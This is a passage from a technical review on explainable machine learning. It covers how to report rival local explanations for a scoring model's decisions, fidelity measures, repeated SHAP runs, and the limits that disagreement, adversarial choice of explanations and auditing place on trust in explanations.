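The main results give the stability of each cluster but not of each woman's membership. Yang and colleagues illustrate each cluster with the woman closest to its centre, who should be a clearer example than a typical member. Even so, the example for the migraine-dominant cluster is hard to read. She is 52, the median age of the whole sample, and her predicted volume is close to the average. Her three largest positive attributions are between 0.061 and 0.068, and her age contributes −0.062. Yang and colleagues present her as a younger patient whose hyperintensities are mainly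 due to migraine. That claim is much stronger than these small attributions support, especially since the model explains only 22% of the variation in volume.

Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues more carefully describe the attributions as predictive associations and the three clusters as hypotheses. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* likewise calls its clusters of hospital patients interpretable at the group level. It finds the cluster centres in one set of patients and applies them to another, then compares the clusters' sizes, predicted risks and actual rates of falls. This tests whether the profiles are useful for hospital-wide planning, but two patients with the same profile may need different precautions.

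An individual's cluster membership can be tested by repeating the clustering on subsamples of the data. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for players in an economic game, whom it sorts into six clusters by how they contribute to a shared fund. Across 100 subsamples, each with 80% of the data, players returned to their original cluster 29.9% of the time on average, compared with 16.7% for random assignment. A player's label is therefore better than a guess but would usually change in a new subsample. The study concludes that the clusters capture systematic tendencies but leave much individual variation unexplained.

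## How to report a case with more than one explanation

An analyst who finds two local models that fit applicant B may have to report them to the applicant, who wants to know why she got her score, to a colleague who wants to repeat the work, or to an outside examiner who wants to check it. A single list of coefficients serves none of them well, because it leaves out the second model and the choices that led to the first.

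### What to include

Some items in the table are published recommendations. The others are inferences from the examples of applicants A, B and C.

| Item | Reason for including it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method, its settings and the neighbourhood it covers | Another width or other reference data can change the coefficients | Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend stating the neighbourhood and why the analyst chose it |
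| Pool of local models and tolerance | The number of explanations depends on both | Inference |
| Fidelity at the case and around it | A good average can hide a large error at the case | Burger recommends it |
| Number of rival explanations, after merging redundant ones | Forty copies of one model are one explanation | Inference |
| What the rivals agree on | These conclusions hold whichever rival the reader uses | Inference |
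| Where the rivals differ, and what the black-box model does there | Advice often depends on exactly this point | Inference |
| What the analyst varied, and how much the explanation changed | The reader can separate noise from real alternatives | Hwang and colleagues and Burger recommend repeated runs |

An applicant mainly needs to know where the competing explanations agree and where they differ. The rest can go in a technical note, as long as she or someone acting for her can get it.

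### Three model reports

These reports use the four local models and the tolerance of 0.01 from the earlier search. They also use the four altered cases for each applicant, each with one result raised or lowered by 0.3. No step involves random sampling, so there is no spread between runs to report.

Applicant C has one explanation:

> Your score is 1.40, from your second test. Your first result (0.30) had no effect and would have mattered only if it had been above 1.40. Technical note: Two of the four local models reproduced your score within the tolerance. We rejected one because it was wrong for all four altered cases. The other, "the score equals the second result", was exact for your case and all four altered cases.

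Applicant A has two redundant ones:

> Your score of 2.00 comes from your first test. Your second result (0.50) would have affected the score only if it had been above 2.00. In technical terms, two local models fit your case and all four altered cases. Their coefficients differ by at most 0.05, so we count them as one explanation and report the exact model.

Applicant B has two rivals:

> Your score is 1.05. It would still be 1.05 without your second result, and it would be 1.00 without your first. If you retake either test and get more than 1.05, your score will rise. Technical note: Three local models fit your case. Two are nearly the same, which leaves two explanations, with errors of 0 and 0.05. Each fits two of the four altered cases, and together they fit all four. Under both explanations, if both results change by the same amount, your score changes by that amount too. The explanations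 give different predictions when only one result changes, so we ran the formula. Adding 0.3 to the first result gives 1.35, and adding 0.3 to the second gives 1.30.

The limits in these reports, such as "above 1.40", are easy to read off a formula this simple. For a real black-box model, the analyst would have to raise the result in small steps until the output starts to change.

### Either test alone, or half of each

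Averaging B's two explanations into one would give her a poor idea of how her results affected her score. The average, 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, outputs 1.025 at her case, which is closer to her true score than g₂'s output is, but it is off by more than 0.1 on all four altered cases.

| Change to B's results | Actual change in score | Change predicted by the average |
|---|---|---|
| First falls to 0 | −0.05 | −0.525 |
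| Second falls to 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Both fall to 0 | −1.05 | −1.025 |
| First rises by 0.3 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Second rises by 0.3 | +0.25 | +0.15 |

The average is right only when both results change together. "Either result alone nearly accounts for the score" is just as short, and B can work out from it that losing one result would lower her score only slightly, while losing both would lower it a lot.

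Two good fits alone don't justify that sentence, though. Suppose the programme used the worse of the two results instead of the better one. B's score would be 1.00, g₂ would be exact and g₁ would be off by 0.05, so the same two local models would still fit her. But a fall in either result would now lower her score, and she would have to improve on both tests to gain more than 0.05. The spider in Mittelstadt and colleagues' example is also a "both" case, since it needs eight legs and no wings. To tell "either" from "both", the analyst can lower one result and run f again. The analyst should report which one holds, because the advice about retakes is opposite in the two cases.

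### Fidelity at the case and around it

Burger recommends keeping the average error over the neighbourhood but also reporting the error at the explained input and in any region that matters for the explanation's purpose. To show whether an error is large, he compares it with that of a simple reference model:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the local model) / (mean squared error of the reference).

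His reference always outputs the average of f over the sample used for fitting. Like R², the skill is 1 for a perfect fit and negative if the local model does worse than the reference. For the 50 cases he chose on a neural network's decision boundary, the average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 within a distance of 0.3 from each case.

For applicant B, the two measurements favour different models. The table uses normally distributed neighbours with a width of 0.25.

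| Local model | Error at B's case | Skill over the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | −0.16 |
| g₂ | 0.05 | −0.82 |
| Least-squares fit (coefficients 0.56 and 0.44) | 0.12 | 0.74 |

A reader who saw only the skill would discard g₁ and g₂, although each is exact on its own side of the border. The error at the case is not enough to distinguish g₂ from an accidental fit. A report on rival explanations is therefore more useful if it also includes where each model fits, as in the technical note for B.

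Burger also recommends checking whether the artificial cases could exist. He added normal noise to five numerical features of census records, and about 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. This is to be expected, because when a person has neither gains nor losses, independent noise makes at least one of them negative 75% of the time. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. LIME's own sampler, tested on six features that left out capital gains and losses, produced only 0.2% impossible records, so the problem depends heavily on which features the data contain. Burger would report fidelity, the validity of the sample and the sensitivity of the explanation separately, because combining them would require judging their relative importance.

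### Several runs instead of one

Hwang and colleagues argue that nobody should present a single SHAP run as *the* explanation. They recommend running the method several times and reporting the distribution, with measures that take the ranking of the features into account. They illustrate this with the German Credit applicant whose top three features kept changing. Four of the six features in their report are:

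| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 runs |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 runs |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 runs |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 runs |

Hwang and colleagues count a feature as part of a stable core if it is in the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant has no stable core, while the median applicant in the dataset has a stable core of three features. Hwang and colleagues are right to offer the rule only as an illustration, because five runs are very few. If a feature makes the top three in three of five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run rate is 15% to 95%.

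One of their rank-aware measures is *rank-biased overlap*, which compares two rankings from the top down. If A(l) is the share of features that the first l places of both rankings have in common, and d is the number of features, then

overlap = (1 − p) · Σ p^(l−1) · A(l) + p^d, with p = 1 − 1/d,

where the sum runs from l = 1 to d. Suppose one run ranks B's first test above her second and another run reverses them. Then A(1) = 0, A(2) = 1 and p = ½, so the overlap is ½·(0 + ½) + ¼ = ½. Comparing only the sets of the top two features would show no difference at all.

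The main argument against repeated runs is the computing time. On one of the datasets, a single run for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs would take five days. But that is only about 48 seconds per borrower for all five runs. An institution that cannot do this for everyone could still do it for a sample and for every disputed decision. Testing a ready-made pool of linear models on a case is faster still, since it takes one output of f and some arithmetic.

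Repeated runs also cannot replace the search for rival explanations, because more SHAP runs for applicant B would only confirm the nearly even split between her tests. A report should include both the spread between runs and the list of rival explanations.

### Intervals from all applicable models

The local models that fit a case might also be used to derive confidence intervals. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest doing this by treating the models as samples from the distribution of possible explanations. They raise the idea in their discussion as future work and did not test it.

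The idea works best for redundant explanations. Applicant A's two models give the first test a coefficient between 0.95 and 1 and the second test a coefficient between 0 and 0.05. A reader can safely use any value in these ranges.

A single interval is misleading for rivals. Suppose 40 models in a large pool fit applicant B, and 30 of them resemble g₁ while 10 resemble g₂. The first test's coefficient then has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The usual interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from −0.12 to 1.62, although every model in the set has a coefficient near 0 or 1. A percentile interval stays within the range of the coefficients but can hide a rival. If only 2 of 100 models resemble g₂, the central 95% of the coefficients leaves them out.

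The word "confidence" is also hard to justify. The split of 30 to 10 reflects how many applicants of each kind the analyst used to build the pool, and it would change if more people with high second results applied. It isn't the probability that g₁ is the right explanation. A sensible use of the proposal is to give one range per group of redundant models, without assigning probabilities to the groups.

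### What people do with conflicting explanations

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how practitioners handle conflicts between explanation methods. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most of the 25 considered explanations to disagree if their top features differed (84%), if those features' signs differed (76%) or if their order differed (72%). Nearly all (96%) thought the numerical values from different methods were not comparable, which supports the emphasis on ranks in Hwang and colleagues' proposal.

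In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers. Each pair explained a neural network's prediction for one criminal defendant, using two different methods. Participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers. Asked which one they would rely on, they gave three main kinds of reason:

- One method was better in general, for instance because of its theory or because it was more recent (33%).
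- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME or SHAP is the right choice for tabular data (23%).

None of these reasons involves checking either explanation against the network. Choosing by intuition is particularly risky when testing whether a model behaves badly, because an accurate explanation of a biased model should look wrong.

Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. The first two groups, 12 of the 14, make up the paper's figure of 86% for people who use arbitrary heuristics or don't know what to do. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that giving someone two conflicting lists without further help is a bad idea.

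These were practitioners comparing methods, and methods can disagree even when only one local model fits. Hwang and colleagues leave for future work how to present varying explanations to non-experts. More detail can also do harm. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

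Applicants may be able to cope with two explanations. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on a review by Tim Miller, who found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes, usually pick out one or two, and tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another. The report for B suits these habits because it gives two causes and explains clearly what would have changed her score. A case with six rival explanations would be much harder to put into words, and the analyst might do better to describe what the explanations have in common and offer to answer specific questions.

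### Who chooses among rivals

If an institution reports only one of several competing explanations, someone has to choose which one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish two situations in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Developers looking for errors in their own model want the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan has an interest in one that the customer can't contest.

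Suppose the programme refuses everyone with a score below 1, and an applicant with results of 0.95 and 0.93 complains that the second test was unfair to her. The programme can reply that her score equals her first result and that the second played no part, an explanation that fits her case exactly. But she would have been admitted if a fair second test had given her 1.05, so her complaint is relevant, as the rival explanation would have shown. The programme can dismiss her complaint without lying or manipulating anything, simply by choosing the explanation that suits it.

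Bordt and colleagues show that a provider has many such choices. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 changes per person that would reverse the decision, each of which could serve as an explanation. In a toy example with two groups of people, switching SHAP's reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other. The provider also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the black-box model. For a classifier of breast tumours, SHAP explanations looked much the same whether the classifier had learned from the real diagnoses or from random labels, so checking whether an explanation looks plausible gives little protection.

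They conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so explanations of this kind are unsuitable where interests conflict. The premise seems right for attributions, but it doesn't make every statement about a decision arbitrary. For example, the programme's model determines whether the applicant above would have got in with a second result of 1.05, and the programme can choose only whether to mention it.

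The programme could limit this choice by committing to one method, width, set of reference data and tolerance before it sees any applications. It could then no longer pick the most convenient explanation for each person, although it could still pick rules that suit it on average. Bordt and colleagues point out that many of these settings have no single reasonable default, so an examiner would find it hard to object to the programme's choices.

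Requiring the programme to report every rival explanation leaves it less choice than requiring only the best fit. Under a best-fit rule, the applicant who complained would still have heard only about her first test. The programme could get round the requirement to report every rival by setting a very strict tolerance or using a pool that contains no model like g₂. The tolerance should therefore come from a standard that the programme already uses, and applicants should be able to propose models for the pool, since testing one takes almost no effort.

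Existing law gives institutions some freedom in choosing which reasons to report. In the United States, Regulation B entitles people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons, and its official commentary forbids lenders that use scoring systems to leave out any principal reason. But the commentary allows several ways of selecting the reasons, including comparisons with the average applicant and with applicants who only just passed, and these methods may pick out different factors. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role and of the main elements of a decision. It covers decisions that significantly affect them and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those used in university admissions. The earlier draft of the Act that Bordt and colleagues examined contained no general duty to explain. Neither the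 US rules nor the Act addresses rival explanations. If two rivals name different main reasons, and tests on the model confirm that changing either factor would have reversed the decision, the most natural reading is that the institution owes the person both. The US commentary discourages only lists of more than four reasons, so giving both is practical.

### What outside auditors can check

If an institution refuses to disclose its model, applicants or a campaign group might try to check its explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how much data this takes in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. In their framework, an explanation is a simple classifier together with the region in which it is supposed to match the black-box model. The auditor tries to estimate how many explanations are wrong for more than a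 chosen share of their region.

The amount of data an audit needs depends mainly on the size of the regions. Let λ be the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the data needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also give a procedure that needs about that much, so an audit is feasible when the regions are large. Small regions require more data because an auditor with n cases can expect only n·λ of them to fall in the smallest region. If that region covers one applicant in 10,000, a group with 10,000 decisions will have about one case there, which is not enough for a test.

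With many features, the regions can be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the class alternates from one sphere to the next. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation of a round region is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in it or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The regions may be larger in real data, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think explanations by Anchors, a method that looks for large regions with a constant prediction, can be audited on tables with few features. Their results don't apply to SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a local classifier.

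They stress that passing such an audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient, and rival explanations show why. The programme could tell B that g₁ holds for everyone whose first result is at least as high as their second. This region contains half of all applicants, and g₁ is exact throughout it, so the explanation would pass easily. But the audit would not reveal that the programme had left out the other explanation.

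Bordt and colleagues advise an auditor who can run the black-box model on new inputs to ignore the institution's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance for discrimination. They add that researchers still need to establish which legal requirements such tests can cover. When several explanations fit a case, direct tests are also more useful than the one the institution gives. If the programme has told the applicant with results of 0.95 and 0.93 that her second test didn't matter, the auditor can raise that result to 1.05, run the model once and see that she gets in.
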